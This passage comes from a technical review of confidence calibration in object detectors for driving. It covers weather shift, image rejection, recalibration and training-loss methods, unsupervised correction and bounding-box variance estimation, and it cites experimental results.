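Averaging over classes can have a similar effect. Kuzucu and colleagues leave a class out of the average when the detector returns no boxes for it. In a test set of 250 images, a rare class such as trains may have only a few examples. If fog pushes the scores of all train boxes below the threshold, the class drops out of the average, however poorly calibrated its scores were in clear weather.

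A third possibility is that fog happens to improve calibration for the boxes the detector still outputs. If the detector is overconfident in clear weather and fog lowers its scores more than the boxes' IoU, the gap between score and IoU narrows. Corruption had a similar effect on the newer classifiers that Hekler and colleagues tested, partly cancelling their underconfidence.

Kuzucu and colleagues do not say which of these effects lowered the error in fog. They also tested three versions of Deformable DETR trained for better calibration, and fog lowered LaECE0 for one and raised it for the other two. A calibration error measured in fog cannot be interpreted without a measure that counts missed objects, such as LRP.

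### Detectors that can refuse an image

A detector that misses most of the objects in a scene would ideally signal that its output is unreliable. Oksuz and colleagues made this a requirement of a task they call self-aware object detection. The detector must first accept or reject each image, then return boxes with calibrated scores for the images it accepts. Rejection is meant to flag the scene for human intervention.

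Oksuz and colleagues built one version of the task for everyday photographs, with detectors trained on COCO, and one for driving, with detectors trained on nuImages. Each version has 155,000 distinct test images. Of these, 45,000 contain familiar classes but come from a new dataset (Obj45K for everyday photographs, BDD45K for driving). The other 110,000 contain no objects from the training classes and come from Objects365, the wildlife collection iNaturalist, and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The researchers also made three corrupted copies of each of the 45,000 images with familiar classes, at severity levels 1, 3 and 5.

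The detector should accept clean images and those at severity 1 and 3, and it is penalized for rejecting them. At severity 5 it may reject an image without penalty, because the image may no longer show enough to detect anything. It should reject every image without a familiar object.

To make this decision, the detector needs one uncertainty value for the whole image. Oksuz and colleagues took 1 minus the score as each box's uncertainty and averaged it over the three most confident boxes. They measured how often a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one; guessing would give 50%. Faster R-CNN reached 94.1% in the everyday version. Averaging over all the boxes gave 84.1%, because a detector returns many low-scoring boxes even on familiar images. Adding the uncertainties up instead of averaging them gave 20.9%.

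Unfamiliar images were harder to detect when they resembled familiar ones. Faster R-CNN scored 99.8% at separating familiar images from images of house numbers, but only 83.7% at separating them from unfamiliar images in Objects365, which are similar everyday photographs. Image-level uncertainty also rose as corruption became more severe, while AP fell.

Using uncertainty to accept or reject an image requires a cut-off, and choosing one normally requires unfamiliar images. Oksuz and colleagues made substitutes by blacking out every labelled object in their validation images, then chose the cut-off that best balanced accepting the originals and rejecting the blacked-out copies. On the real test, Faster R-CNN's balanced accuracy, which combines the rates of accepting familiar images and rejecting unfamiliar ones, was 87.7% with this cut-off and 83.2% with one set to accept 95% of familiar images.

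Detection awareness quality is a single score that combines balanced accuracy, quality on the clean familiar images, and quality on the corrupted ones. Each quality score combines LRP with LaECE. All the combinations use the harmonic mean, which is pulled towards the lowest value, so good calibration cannot make up for poor detection. The best scores were 43.5% in the everyday version, from a self-aware Deformable DETR, and 44.7% in the driving version, from a detector based on ATSS.

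Weak detection accounts for most of the shortfall. These detectors had their scores corrected on validation images, and on BDD45K the ATSS version had a LaECE of only 8.8%. Its LRP, however, was 71.5%, compared with 53.2% on validation images from nuImages. Corruption made the contrast sharper:

| Self-aware detector | LRP, nuImages validation | LaECE, BDD45K | LRP, BDD45K | LaECE, BDD45K corrupted | LRP, BDD45K corrupted |
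|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 54.3 | 9.5 | 73.1 | 7.2 | 83.0 |
| ATSS | 53.2 | 8.8 | 71.5 | 6.8 | 81.5 |

As in the Cityscapes fog, calibration error fell while detection got worse. The option to reject images may have contributed, since boxes from rejected images are left out of the calibration error. In the everyday version, LaECE rose slightly under corruption for all four detectors. Without the correction, LaECE on BDD45K was 26.5% for Faster R-CNN and 16.8% for ATSS.

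The task has two weaknesses as a test for driving. First, Oksuz and colleagues treat Obj45K and BDD45K as in-distribution, arguing that scenes change over time in any real use. Kuzucu and colleagues, two of whom had designed the task, later objected that measuring how much of the error is due to shift requires a test set from the training distribution. Second, the unfamiliar images contain no familiar objects, so the task does not test mixed scenes. On a street with ten cars and one overturned trailer, the three most confident boxes would probably lie on cars, and the detector would accept the image.

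### Real fog, rain, snow and night

Simulated weather leaves out effects such as headlight glare. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, tested detectors on real bad weather. They trained five models on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on 3,563 more of the same kind, then on images from ACDC, a dataset of streets in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They counted a box as correct if its class was right and its IoU exceeded 0.5. The table gives the calibration error in percent and the share of AP that each detector lost at night, averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people:

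| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | AP lost at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 20.2 | 24.4 | 28.4 | 23.7 | 25.6 | 50% |
| DETR | 43.8 | 53.1 | 54.8 | 53.9 | 57.9 | 63% |

Mahin and colleagues' figures don't establish their conclusion that the YOLO models give the most reliable confidence scores in bad weather. They do not state a minimum score for the boxes in the calculation, and YOLO models are often evaluated with a minimum close to zero, which admits many boxes with near-zero scores that lower the calibration error. If a detector returned 300 boxes per image, of which 30 were overconfident by 15 percentage points and the other 270 had near-zero scores, its calibration error would be about 1.5%. Errors this small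 could therefore hide serious miscalibration among the boxes a vehicle would act on.

The error also pools all four classes, and cars make up 76% of the labelled objects in fog and 69% at night. Bad weather harmed car detection least. YOLO11m lost 22% of its AP for cars at night but 91% for trucks.

The truck figure is based on only 22 trucks in the night images, and the fog images contain only 23 buses. All three YOLO models had a night-time truck recall of 0.2273, or 5 out of 22, so detecting one more truck would have raised recall by almost 5 percentage points. Because the average AP weights the four classes equally, those 22 trucks determine a quarter of each night score. The test sets have 490 images for fog, 496 for snow and 487 for night, but 1,661 for rain. ACDC's creators published only about 1,000 images for each condition, and Mahin and colleagues do not explain the larger number.

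The design also mixes a change of weather with a change of place. The clear test images come from the training dataset, recorded in the United States, and the bad-weather images all come from ACDC, recorded in Switzerland, so any difference may be due to the weather, the place, the camera or the labelling. Clear images of the same Swiss streets would have separated these effects. Mahin and colleagues also trained each model only once, so they cannot estimate how much the results vary between training runs.

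DETR's results need particular caution, because its AP was only 28% in clear weather, compared with 56% for Faster R-CNN. Training alone can greatly change calibration. When Kuzucu and colleagues trained Deformable DETR on Cityscapes for four times as long and with larger images, its D-ECE in clear weather fell from 13.8% to 2.9%.

The precision and recall figures are more informative than the calibration errors. YOLOv8m's precision for pedestrians was 0.74 in clear weather and 0.78 at night, but its recall fell from 0.54 to 0.32, so at night it missed about two in three pedestrians. Faster R-CNN's recall for cars fell only from 0.81 to 0.69, but its precision dropped from 0.48 to 0.18, so at night more than four in five of its car boxes were false positives. Calibration error includes false positives but not missed objects, which may be why it rose for Faster R-CNN and fell for the YOLO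 models. The study does not give the score thresholds behind these figures, and they may differ between detectors and conditions.

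## Correcting detection scores during and after training

Two methods can correct a detector's scores when they are too high or too low. Recalibration leaves the trained network unchanged and adjusts its scores with a small function fitted on a calibration set of labelled images not used in training. The other method retrains the detector with an extra loss term that penalises miscalibrated scores. Papers published in 2023 reported that extra loss terms worked better, but in 2024 Kuzucu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a more careful form of recalibration and found the opposite.

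### Three ways to rescale a score

Many detectors compute a raw number for each class, called the logit, and convert it to a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function σ. The logit of a score p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Temperature scaling divides the logit by a number T, the temperature:

corrected score = σ(logit / T)

A box scored 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, so its logit is ln 9, or 2.20. Dividing the logit by a temperature of 2 gives 1.10, which the sigmoid converts to a score of 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1. Temperatures above 1 pull scores towards 0.5, and temperatures below 1 push them towards 0 and 1.

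The engineer chooses the temperature T that gives the lowest average loss on the calibration set. The loss is −ln(score) for a correct box and −ln(1 − score) for an incorrect one, using the score after scaling. If 75 of 100 boxes scored 0.9 are correct, the average loss is 0.65 at a temperature of 1 and 0.56 at a temperature of 2. A temperature of 2 is best for these boxes because it lowers their scores to 0.75, the share that are correct.

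Temperature scaling applies the same temperature to every score. At T = 2, a score of 0.5 stays the same and a score of 0.1 rises to 0.25. If the detector is overconfident at both low and high scores, a temperature above 1 makes the low scores worse while it improves the high ones.

Platt scaling adds a shift to the formula:

corrected score = σ(a × logit + b)

Here a, which may not be negative, does the work of 1/T, and b moves all the logits up or down. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, every score in the table falls except the lowest, which rises less than it does under temperature scaling:

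| Original score | Temperature scaling, T = 2 | Platt scaling, a = 0.5, b = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Isotonic regression assumes no formula at all. It looks for the corrected scores that fit the outcomes most closely, measured by squared error, on the sole condition that a higher original score never gets a lower corrected one. Suppose the calibration set has six boxes and the target for each is its IoU with the object:

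| Original score | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Corrected score | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The box scored 0.5 has a higher IoU than the box scored 0.6, so the method replaces both targets with their average. It does the same for the boxes scored 0.8 and 0.9. The fitted curve can take any rising shape, which suits detectors whose errors differ between low and high scores. However, some boxes with different scores end up tied, and the fit needs enough boxes at every score level to average out noise.

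None of the three methods can distinguish between two boxes of the same class and score. In *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection*, Pathiraja, Gunawardhana and Khan (2023) object to temperature scaling on these grounds, because it lowers the confidence of correct predictions as well as wrong ones. The same objection applies to any correction that depends on the score alone.

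### Fitting the correction to a detector

A classifier's prediction is right or wrong, so the target for fitting is 1 or 0. For a detector the engineer must first decide what the score should mean. Kuzucu and colleagues wanted it to match the IoU, as their measure LaECE0 requires. For Platt scaling they therefore replaced the cost of a right or wrong prediction with

−(IoU × ln(score) + (1 − IoU) × ln(1 − score))

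For a group of boxes that share a score, this loss is lowest when the corrected score equals their mean IoU. The ideal corrected score for the five boxes scored 0.9 in the earlier car example is therefore their mean IoU of 0.69. For isotonic regression, the researchers used the IoU as the target, as in the table of six boxes.

The calibration measure that improves depends on the target used to fit the correction. On COCO, fitting isotonic regression to right-or-wrong targets cut the D-ECE of Deformable DETR from 12.8% to 1.3% but raised its LaECE from 13.2% to 15.7%. Fitting it for LaECE instead lowered LaECE to 8.9% but left D-ECE at 10.2%. A well-fitted correction can thus leave a detector miscalibrated for a planner that interprets the score differently, such as one that treats 0.8 as the probability that a pedestrian is there when the score was fitted to IoU.

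The other decision is which boxes to fit on. If a detector's many low-scoring boxes all enter the fit, they dominate it, and the correction is most accurate for boxes that the deployed system will discard. Kuzucu and colleagues avoid this with a procedure in three steps, which they carry out separately for every class:

1. Find the score threshold at which the localisation-recall-precision error (LRP) is lowest on the calibration set, and discard every box below it.
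2. Fit a Platt or isotonic calibrator to the boxes that remain, with their IoU as the target.
3. Correct the scores of the calibration boxes, and search again for the threshold with the lowest LRP. This becomes the operating threshold.

The second threshold search is necessary because the calibrator changes the scale of the scores. Suppose the thresholds for cars are 0.30 before correction and 0.25 after it. The detector discards a box scored 0.28 before calibration. If the calibrator lowers a score of 0.35 to 0.22, the detector discards that box too. A box whose score drops from 0.9 to 0.69 passes both thresholds and goes to the planner.

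Temperature scaling with one temperature for all classes and boxes hardly helped Deformable DETR, even when fitted on images from the same dataset as the test images. It changed the calibration error (LaECE0) from 12.7% to 12.5% on COCO and from 20.3% to 20.9% on Cityscapes. Discarding low-scoring boxes and fitting a temperature for each class reduced the error to 10.6% and 12.7%, respectively. Platt scaling, which also adds a shift, reduced it to 9.6% on both datasets, and isotonic regression reduced it to 7.7% on COCO and 9.0% on Cityscapes.

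Isotonic regression also worked on all 14 detectors that the group tried on COCO, reducing their LaECE0 to between 6.7% and 8.9%. The error of UP-DETR, which had been the worst, fell from 34.4% to 8.2%. Accuracy barely changed, since a rising function keeps boxes of the same class in order. Most of the difference between detectors in how well their scores match IoU is therefore easy to remove, at least on familiar images, and a detector's raw calibration is a weak reason to choose it over another.

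The error for individual boxes fell much less. LaACE0, the average gap between each box's score and its own IoU, dropped from 27.1% to 23.1% for Deformable DETR. A calibrator can set a group's average score correctly, but it cannot distinguish two boxes that have the same score and IoUs of 0.9 and 0.3.

Rare classes limit the per-class approach. On LVIS, where some of the roughly 1,000 classes have only one object in the validation images, isotonic regression reduced the LaECE0 of Mask R-CNN only from 25.2% to 17.1%. If no box of a class passes the calibration threshold, the procedure leaves that class's scores uncorrected. In road scenes, wheelchair users and animals may have too few examples for a reliable fit.

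### Loss terms that act during training

Researchers who prefer to correct scores during training argue that a held-out calibration set is not always available. They add that a single temperature depends on the network and data used to fit it, whereas an extra loss term can adjust all the network's weights.

Two of these loss terms, MbLS and MDCA, come from image classification and ignore box position. MbLS limits how far one class's logit can rise above the others. MDCA penalises gaps between confidence and accuracy for every class, including those the model did not predict. TCD and BPC are for detectors. TCD constrains the class predictions and also penalises the difference between a box's confidence and its IoU.

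Pathiraja and colleagues proposed another training loss, MCCL, that uses the network's uncertainty. During training, the network makes several passes over each image with Monte Carlo dropout. The researchers measure how much the class logits vary between passes at each location matched to a real object. They convert this variance, d, into a certainty, 1 − tanh(d), which is 1 if the passes agree perfectly and approaches 0 as they diverge. They calculate a similar certainty for the box coordinates.

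MCCL adds a loss with two parts. The first averages the confidence and certainty for each class over all matched locations in a batch, and penalises the difference between that average and the share of locations that belong to the class. The second penalises the difference between the IoU of the mean box from the passes and its certainty. If the mean box has an IoU of 0.6 with a car but the passes agree closely enough to give a certainty of 0.9, the penalty is 0.3.

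The class part of MCCL can penalize a network for a steady, correct prediction. If a class is absent from the batch and the network gives it a confidence of 0 in every pass, the certainty is 1, and the average of confidence and certainty is 0.5, although the target is 0. Both parts also leave out locations that match no object, where many false positives arise. Pathiraja and colleagues nevertheless report that MCCL consistently lowered D-ECE on familiar and shifted images, for both FCOS and Deformable DETR.

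*Cal-DETR* (Munir, Khan and colleagues, 2023) estimates uncertainty in transformer detectors without extra forward passes. These detectors refine their predictions through a stack of decoder layers, each of which produces its own class logits. Cal-DETR takes the variance u of a logit across the layers and multiplies the final logit by 1 − tanh(u). For a logit of 2.20 (a score of 0.9), a variance of 0.5 gives a factor of 0.54, which lowers the score to 0.77. This is equivalent to using a separate temperature for each box and class, here about 1.9. The detector is trained on the rescaled logits.

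Cal-DETR also adds a loss term based on mixed predictions. Suppose an image has three matched predictions, for a car, a person and a bicycle. The method averages their logits, then blends each prediction's logits with that average, weighted 0.9 to 0.1. The label for the blended car prediction becomes 0.9 car, 0.05 person and 0.05 bicycle. Training partly on labels between 0 and 1 discourages extreme confidence scores. On COCO, rescaling the logits lowered D-ECE from 12.8% to 11.0%, mixing alone lowered it to 9.5%, and the two together lowered it to 8.4%.

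Munir and colleagues tested Deformable DETR with several of these methods on familiar and shifted images. The table gives D-ECE in percent:

| Training images | Test images | No correction | Temperature scaling | TCD | Cal-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | COCO | 12.8 | 14.2 | 11.8 | 8.4 |
| COCO | COCO, corrupted | 10.8 | 12.3 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| Cityscapes | Cityscapes | 13.8 | 12.6 | 11.9 | 8.4 |
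| Cityscapes | Foggy Cityscapes | 19.5 | 14.6 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
| Cityscapes | BDD100K, daylight | 11.7 | 24.5 | 12.8 | 11.4 |
| Sim10k | Sim10k | 10.3 | 15.7 | 8.6 | 6.2 |
| Sim10k | BDD100K, cars | 7.3 | 10.5 | 6.6 | 6.3 |

Cal-DETR had the lowest error in every row. The benefit was smaller when a detector trained on Cityscapes was tested on a different driving dataset, where D-ECE fell by only 0.3 points. The benefit also varied between detectors. On COCO, Cal-DETR reduced the error of DINO, another transformer detector, from 15.5% to 11.7%, but reduced UP-DETR's only from 25.5% to 23.9%.

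Temperature scaling did worse than no correction in five of the seven rows, so these results made recalibration look like a poor choice.

### Why the ranking reversed

Kuzucu and colleagues compared their calibrators with five of the training methods on half of COCO's validation images and fitted the calibrators on the other half. They began with the evaluation that the training papers had used, which is D-ECE on boxes scored above 0.3, for Deformable DETR:

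| Method | D-ECE (%) | AP |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.8 | 44.1 |
| MbLS | 15.6 | 44.3 |
| TCD | 12.4 | 44.0 |
| MDCA | 12.2 | 43.8 |
| BPC | 9.8 | 43.6 |
| Cal-DETR | 8.7 | 44.4 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted on Objects365 | 14.2 | 44.1 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted on COCO | 1.3 | 44.1 |
| Platt scaling, fitted on COCO | 0.9 | 44.1 |

The two rows for isotonic regression explain much of the disagreement. Earlier papers had calibrated on a separate dataset, using Objects365 for COCO and BDD100K for Cityscapes, to keep the test images untouched. This introduced a dataset shift between the calibration set and the test set. Isotonic regression almost eliminated the calibration error when fitted on COCO images, but fitting it on Objects365 images made the error worse than no correction. Choosing the operating thresholds on the separate dataset also reduced accuracy, raising LRP error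 from 57.3% to 61.5% on COCO and from 57.2% to 60.3% on Cityscapes.

Temperature scaling failed for Munir and colleagues even when the calibration images closely resembled the test images, so the choice of dataset doesn't fully explain the failure. For Sim10k, they fitted the temperature on spare images from Sim10k itself, and D-ECE still rose from 10.3% to 15.7%. For the detector trained on Cityscapes, they fitted it on BDD100K, and the error on BDD100K more than doubled. The form of the correction is a plausible cause, because a single temperature can't lower scores on both sides of 0.5 and the same temperature applies to all classes.

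The threshold of 0.3 also favoured Cal-DETR, and at every other setting even temperature scaling fitted on Objects365 beat it clearly.

The last cause was insufficient training. Cityscapes has about 3,000 training images, some 40 times fewer than COCO, yet earlier papers had trained on it with COCO's schedule of 50 passes through the data. Under that schedule, Cal-DETR was much better calibrated than plain Deformable DETR. When Kuzucu and colleagues retrained both for 200 passes with larger images, the plain detector did better, with a D-ECE of 2.9% and an AP of 36.1, compared with 4.0% and 34.9 for Cal-DETR. Most of the improvement credited to Cal-DETR's loss on Cityscapes disappeared once the baseline had enough training, though a gap of about one percentage point is too small to show that the loss does harm.

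Kuzucu and colleagues designed both the calibrators in this comparison and the measure LaECE0, and a method fitted to IoU will naturally do well on a measure based on IoU. This does not explain the D-ECE results, because the training methods were designed for D-ECE. Kuzucu and colleagues also had to write their own version of TCD for Deformable DETR on Cityscapes. Its D-ECE was 30.9%, far worse than the 11.9% that Munir and colleagues had reported under the shorter schedule, so that result is weak evidence about TCD itself. The comparison also leaves out MCCL.

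An engineer can also recalibrate a detector trained with either kind of loss. Cal-DETR had a slightly lower LRP error than the plain detector on COCO (56.2% against 57.3%), and this advantage would remain after recalibration as long as the calibrator preserves the ranking of the boxes by score. Accuracy may therefore be a better reason than calibration for using such a loss.

Calibrating a trained detector mainly requires a labelled set from the right distribution, which need not be large. For Cityscapes, Kuzucu and colleagues used only 250 calibration images, with about 21 labelled objects each. An engineer can fit the calibrators during the detector's usual validation, whereas a new loss requires retraining the network.

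### What happens to a corrected detector under shift

A calibrator fitted on clear images carries their relation between score and IoU into every other condition. Kuzucu and colleagues applied the calibrators for Deformable DETR, without refitting, to the shifted test sets. The table gives LaECE0 in percent:

| Test images | No correction | Cal-DETR | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
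| COCO, clean | 12.7 | 11.6 | 9.6 | 7.7 |
| COCO, corrupted | 14.6 | 13.8 | 12.8 | 10.7 |
| Obj45K | 16.4 | 18.8 | 17.0 | 17.2 |
| Cityscapes, clear | 20.3 | 21.3 | 9.6 | 9.0 |
| Cityscapes, corrupted | 21.4 | 23.0 | 17.7 | 16.4 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 18.5 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 10.0 |

In fog, isotonic regression cut the calibration error from 18.5% to 10.0%, almost as low as in clear weather. On Cityscapes images with other corruptions, it lost more than half of its benefit. On the Obj45K photographs, it raised the error from 16.4% to 17.2%.

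A fixed correction helps only while the detector's scores err in the same direction as on the calibration images. Suppose boxes scored 0.8 have a mean IoU of 0.7 on those images, so the calibrator lowers their scores to 0.7. If their mean IoU is 0.5 in fog, the corrected scores are 0.2 too high instead of 0.3. If it is 0.85 in a new city, the original scores were 0.05 too low and the corrected ones are 0.15 too low. Fog apparently left the direction of the error mostly unchanged, but the new photographs reversed it for enough classes and scores to cancel the benefit.

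A correction fitted on Objects365 made scores worse on COCO, and one fitted on COCO made them worse on Obj45K, whose photographs come from Objects365. No method solved the problem. Four of the five training methods had a higher LaECE0 on Obj45K than the uncorrected detector, and the fifth, TCD, was lower by 0.1 points. Isotonic regression reduced the average error of individual boxes from 35.8% to 33.3%, but a system that relies on the average score of many boxes would have been better off with the raw scores.

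No correction recovered the accuracy lost to the shift. With isotonic regression, fog still raised LRP error from 56.8% to 69.5%, about the same increase as without it. On Obj45K, LRP error was 72.0% both before and after correction. After recalibration, a detector may give one car in a foggy scene a well-calibrated score of 0.6 and miss another car entirely, and the corrected output does not reveal the missed car.

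The fog result therefore supports recalibration only for making the scores of the remaining boxes more credible when weather degrades images that otherwise resemble the calibration data. It isn't evidence that the same correction will work in a new country. On Obj45K, recalibration did harm, and an engineer without labels could not have known.

### Correcting scores without new labels

With labelled images from the new conditions, one could fit the correction directly, but drawing boxes takes time, and a vehicle may enter those conditions before anyone has labelled images from them. Unlabelled images are much easier to collect, and several methods try to use them to adapt a correction fitted on labelled source images to the new conditions. Most assume covariate shift, in which the distribution of images changes but the probability of each label given the image stays the same.

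Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each labelled source image x by the density ratio p_target(x) / p_source(x), so images that are more common in the target conditions than in the source count for more. The average weighted loss over the source images then equals, in expectation, the average unweighted loss over the target images.

Suppose that 90% of the calibration images are from the day and 10% from the night, but the vehicle will drive half the time in each. Day images get a weight of 0.5 / 0.9, or 0.56, and night images a weight of 0.5 / 0.1, or 5. If boxes scored 0.8 are correct 80% of the time by day and 50% by night, and are equally common in day and night images, the unweighted data give a corrected score of 0.77. The weighted data give 0.65, which is correct for the new mix.

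Night images now carry half the total weight although they are a tenth of the data, so a few unusual ones can distort the fit. If the calibration set has no night images, the ratio is infinite and there is nothing to weight. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) note in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that importance weighting is known to become unstable when the ratio is large or unbounded. Engineers must also estimate the ratio from images alone. The method is therefore weakest in the conditions that differ most from the calibration data.

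Another approach is to distort the calibration images before fitting the temperature, so that they stand in for shifted data. This needs no images from the target conditions, but it assumes that the distortions resemble the shift the vehicle will meet. A related method, PseudoCal, blends images to synthesise pseudo-target data, and Dong and colleagues point out that its success depends on how closely these data resemble the real target.

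Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, argues that methods based on reweighted source data are too optimistic about how accurate the model will be on the target. His alternative matches the model's confidence on the target images to an estimate of its accuracy there. It relies on the fact that calibration error depends only on the average accuracy in each bin, so nobody needs to know which individual predictions are right. The method has four steps:

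1. Measure the model's accuracy on the labelled source images, and estimate its accuracy on the target images with one of several existing techniques that need no labels.
2. Sort each set of images by confidence and divide it into the same number of equally large bins.
3. Multiply the source accuracy in each bin by the ratio of target accuracy to source accuracy.
4. Choose the temperature at which the model's average confidence in the target bins comes closest to these rescaled accuracies.

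If accuracy is 80% on the source images and an estimated 60% on the target images, the ratio is 0.75. For a source bin with 90% accuracy, the goal for the corresponding target bin is then 67.5%. The method assumes that accuracy falls by the same proportion at all levels of confidence. The ratios were roughly similar across bins in Penso's experiments, but a detector that becomes confidently wrong about one kind of object would break the assumption. The result is also limited by the quality of the target accuracy estimate.

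Dong and colleagues showed that, under covariate shift, a model calibrated on the source images stays calibrated on the target images if and only if the average true probability that its prediction is correct is the same in both sets at every confidence level. For each level, the average is taken over all images to which the model gives that confidence. The two sets of images can otherwise differ.

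Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.8 to equal numbers of clear and blurred source images, and is right on 90% of the clear ones and 70% of the blurred ones. Its average accuracy is 80%, so it is calibrated at this confidence. If four in five of the target images at this confidence are blurred, the average drops to 74% and the model is overconfident. If the target images were all of medium sharpness and the model was right on 80% of them, the images would have changed but the calibration would not.

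The expectation consistency loss turns this condition into a training penalty. Because the true probabilities are unknown, a second classification head estimates them, trained on the network's internal features with labels from the source images. The method groups source and target images by confidence and penalises any difference between the two sets' average estimates in each group. Groups with more target images receive more weight.

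The approach avoids density ratios but depends heavily on the second head, which was trained with labels only from the source images. If the head is as wrong about a blurred target image as the original classifier, the two averages can agree while the true accuracies differ. Like importance weighting, the method also requires the relation between images and labels to stay the same.

In their tests, Dong and colleagues trained classifiers on two sets of handwritten digits and applied them to SVHN, the photographs of house numbers. The expected calibration error of LeNet-5, a small network, was:

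| Method | ECE on SVHN (%) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 61.9 |
| Temperature scaling | 61.3 |
| TransCal (importance weighting) | 63.7 |
| PseudoCal | 52.4 |
| DRL (training for the worst plausible shift) | 23.7 |
| Expectation consistency loss | 21.5 |
| Correction with target labels | 1.0 |

The new loss had the lowest calibration error of the methods without target labels, 21.5%, and accuracy changed by less than two percentage points. That error is still far too high to take the confidence at face value, and with target labels it would have been about 1%. The shift was smaller when the target was one of the handwritten sets and the source combined the other with SVHN, and the loss reduced LeNet-5's calibration error to between 8% and 9%.

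Dong and colleagues tested only image classifiers, as did Penso, and detectors pose problems that these tests do not cover. Deshmukh and colleagues explain that theory about how classifiers adapt to new data assumes a fixed distribution of inputs, but the part of a detector that scores boxes receives candidates that the detector itself proposes. If fog or a training penalty changes the network's features, the set of boxes to be scored changes too. A method that matches average confidence between source and target could then compare nearby cars in fog with a mixture of nearby and distant cars in clear weather.

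The assumption that labels keep their relation to images is also harder to satisfy, because annotation styles can differ even if the streets look the same. Penso's method would need an estimate of the share of boxes that are correct in the new conditions, and both that share and the total number of boxes change with the weather. The source images and the unlabelled target images do not show how many objects the detector has missed.

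Even a modest number of target labels may therefore help more than a sophisticated correction without them. On Cityscapes, 250 labelled images from the target distribution were enough to cut LaECE0 by more than half. An engineer deploying a detector in a new city could label a similar number of frames there, refit the calibrators, and use the same labels to count missed objects.

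## Predicting how uncertain a bounding box is

A confidence score doesn't measure how far each edge of a bounding box might be from the object's true edge, so some detectors also predict a range for each edge. For example, two cars might both score 0.9, but the left edge of one box is probably accurate to within 2 pixels, while the other could be 20 pixels off because the car is half hidden behind a van.

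### A mean and a variance for every edge

An ordinary detector outputs four numbers for a box, such as the positions of its left, top, right and bottom edges. A probabilistic detector treats each number as the mean of a Gaussian distribution and also predicts its variance, using extra outputs called the variance head. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, σ (the previous section used σ for the sigmoid function). If σ is 4 pixels and the prediction is calibrated, the true edge lies within 4 pixels of the mean about 68% of the time and within 8 pixels about 95% of the time.

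Datasets contain true boxes but no true variances, so the network has to learn the variance from its own errors. It does so through the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. For one edge with an error of e pixels, and leaving out a constant, this loss is

loss = e² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

The first term penalises errors that are large compared with σ, and the second penalises a large σ. For an error of 4 pixels:

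| σ (pixels) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 0.00 | 8.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.39 | 1.89 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 2.77 | 2.80 |

The loss is lowest when σ equals the size of the error. The error on a new image is unknown, so the network minimizes its average loss by predicting the typical error (the root mean square) for edges that look similar. A σ four times too small raises the loss by 6.1 above its minimum, compared with only 0.9 for a σ four times too large.

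The predicted variance also affects how the network learns edge positions. The gradient that corrects a predicted edge is e/σ², where e is the error, so a 4-pixel error gives a gradient of 4 when σ is 1 but only 0.25 when σ is 4. An edge with a high predicted variance therefore has little influence on training. This is useful if the label is sloppy, but it also means the network learns less from boxes that are difficult but correctly labelled.

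### What early detectors used the variance for

*Bounding Box Regression with Uncertainty for Accurate Object Detection* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) adds a variance head to Faster R-CNN and related detectors because box labels can be ambiguous, as when a tree hides the end of a train. The head outputs ln σ² instead of σ, because dividing by a very small σ can make the gradients explode early in training.

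Variance voting uses the predicted variances when removing duplicate boxes. Ordinary non-maximum suppression deletes the neighbours of the highest-scoring box, even if one of them has more accurate edges. Variance voting instead moves each edge of the kept box to a weighted average of its own position and its neighbours' positions. Each box's weight is exp(−(1 − IoU)² / 0.02) / σ², where IoU is its overlap with the kept box and σ² is the variance predicted for that edge.

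Suppose the kept box is 80 pixels wide, with its left edge at 100 and a σ of 4. A neighbour that differs only in its left edge, at 108 with a σ of 2, has an IoU of 0.9 with it. The weights are 0.063 for the kept box and 0.152 for the neighbour, so the left edge moves to 105.7.

On COCO, the new loss alone raised the AP of one Faster R-CNN model from 23.6 to 26.4. Adding variance voting and a gentler form of suppression raised it to 29.1, and processing time grew only from 99 to 101 milliseconds per image. Variance voting raised AP from 28.5 to 30.4 at an IoU of 0.75 but hardly changed it at 0.5, as expected, since it adjusts boxes without finding new objects.

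Choi, Chun and colleagues (2019), in *Gaussian YOLOv3*, used the variance to lower scores. Their detector predicts a variance for the box's centre, width and height, squeezes each one into the range from 0 to 1, and averages them. The final score is

score = objectness × class score × (1 − average uncertainty)

Objectness is the network's estimate that the box contains any object. A box with an objectness of 0.9 and a class score of 0.9 would score 0.81 in plain YOLOv3, but an average uncertainty of 0.3 lowers that to 0.57. Compared with plain YOLOv3, the method cut false positives by about 41% on both KITTI, a German driving dataset, and BDD100K. It also found 7.3% more true positives on KITTI and 4.3% more on BDD100K, with 0.04% more computation.

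Both papers showed that variances can improve accuracy, but this does not mean the variances are correct. If every variance in He's detector were ten times too large, variance voting would give exactly the same boxes, because only the ratios between weights matter. A planner that leaves a margin of two standard deviations around a pedestrian also needs the variances to be the right size.

### Distributions that are wider than necessary

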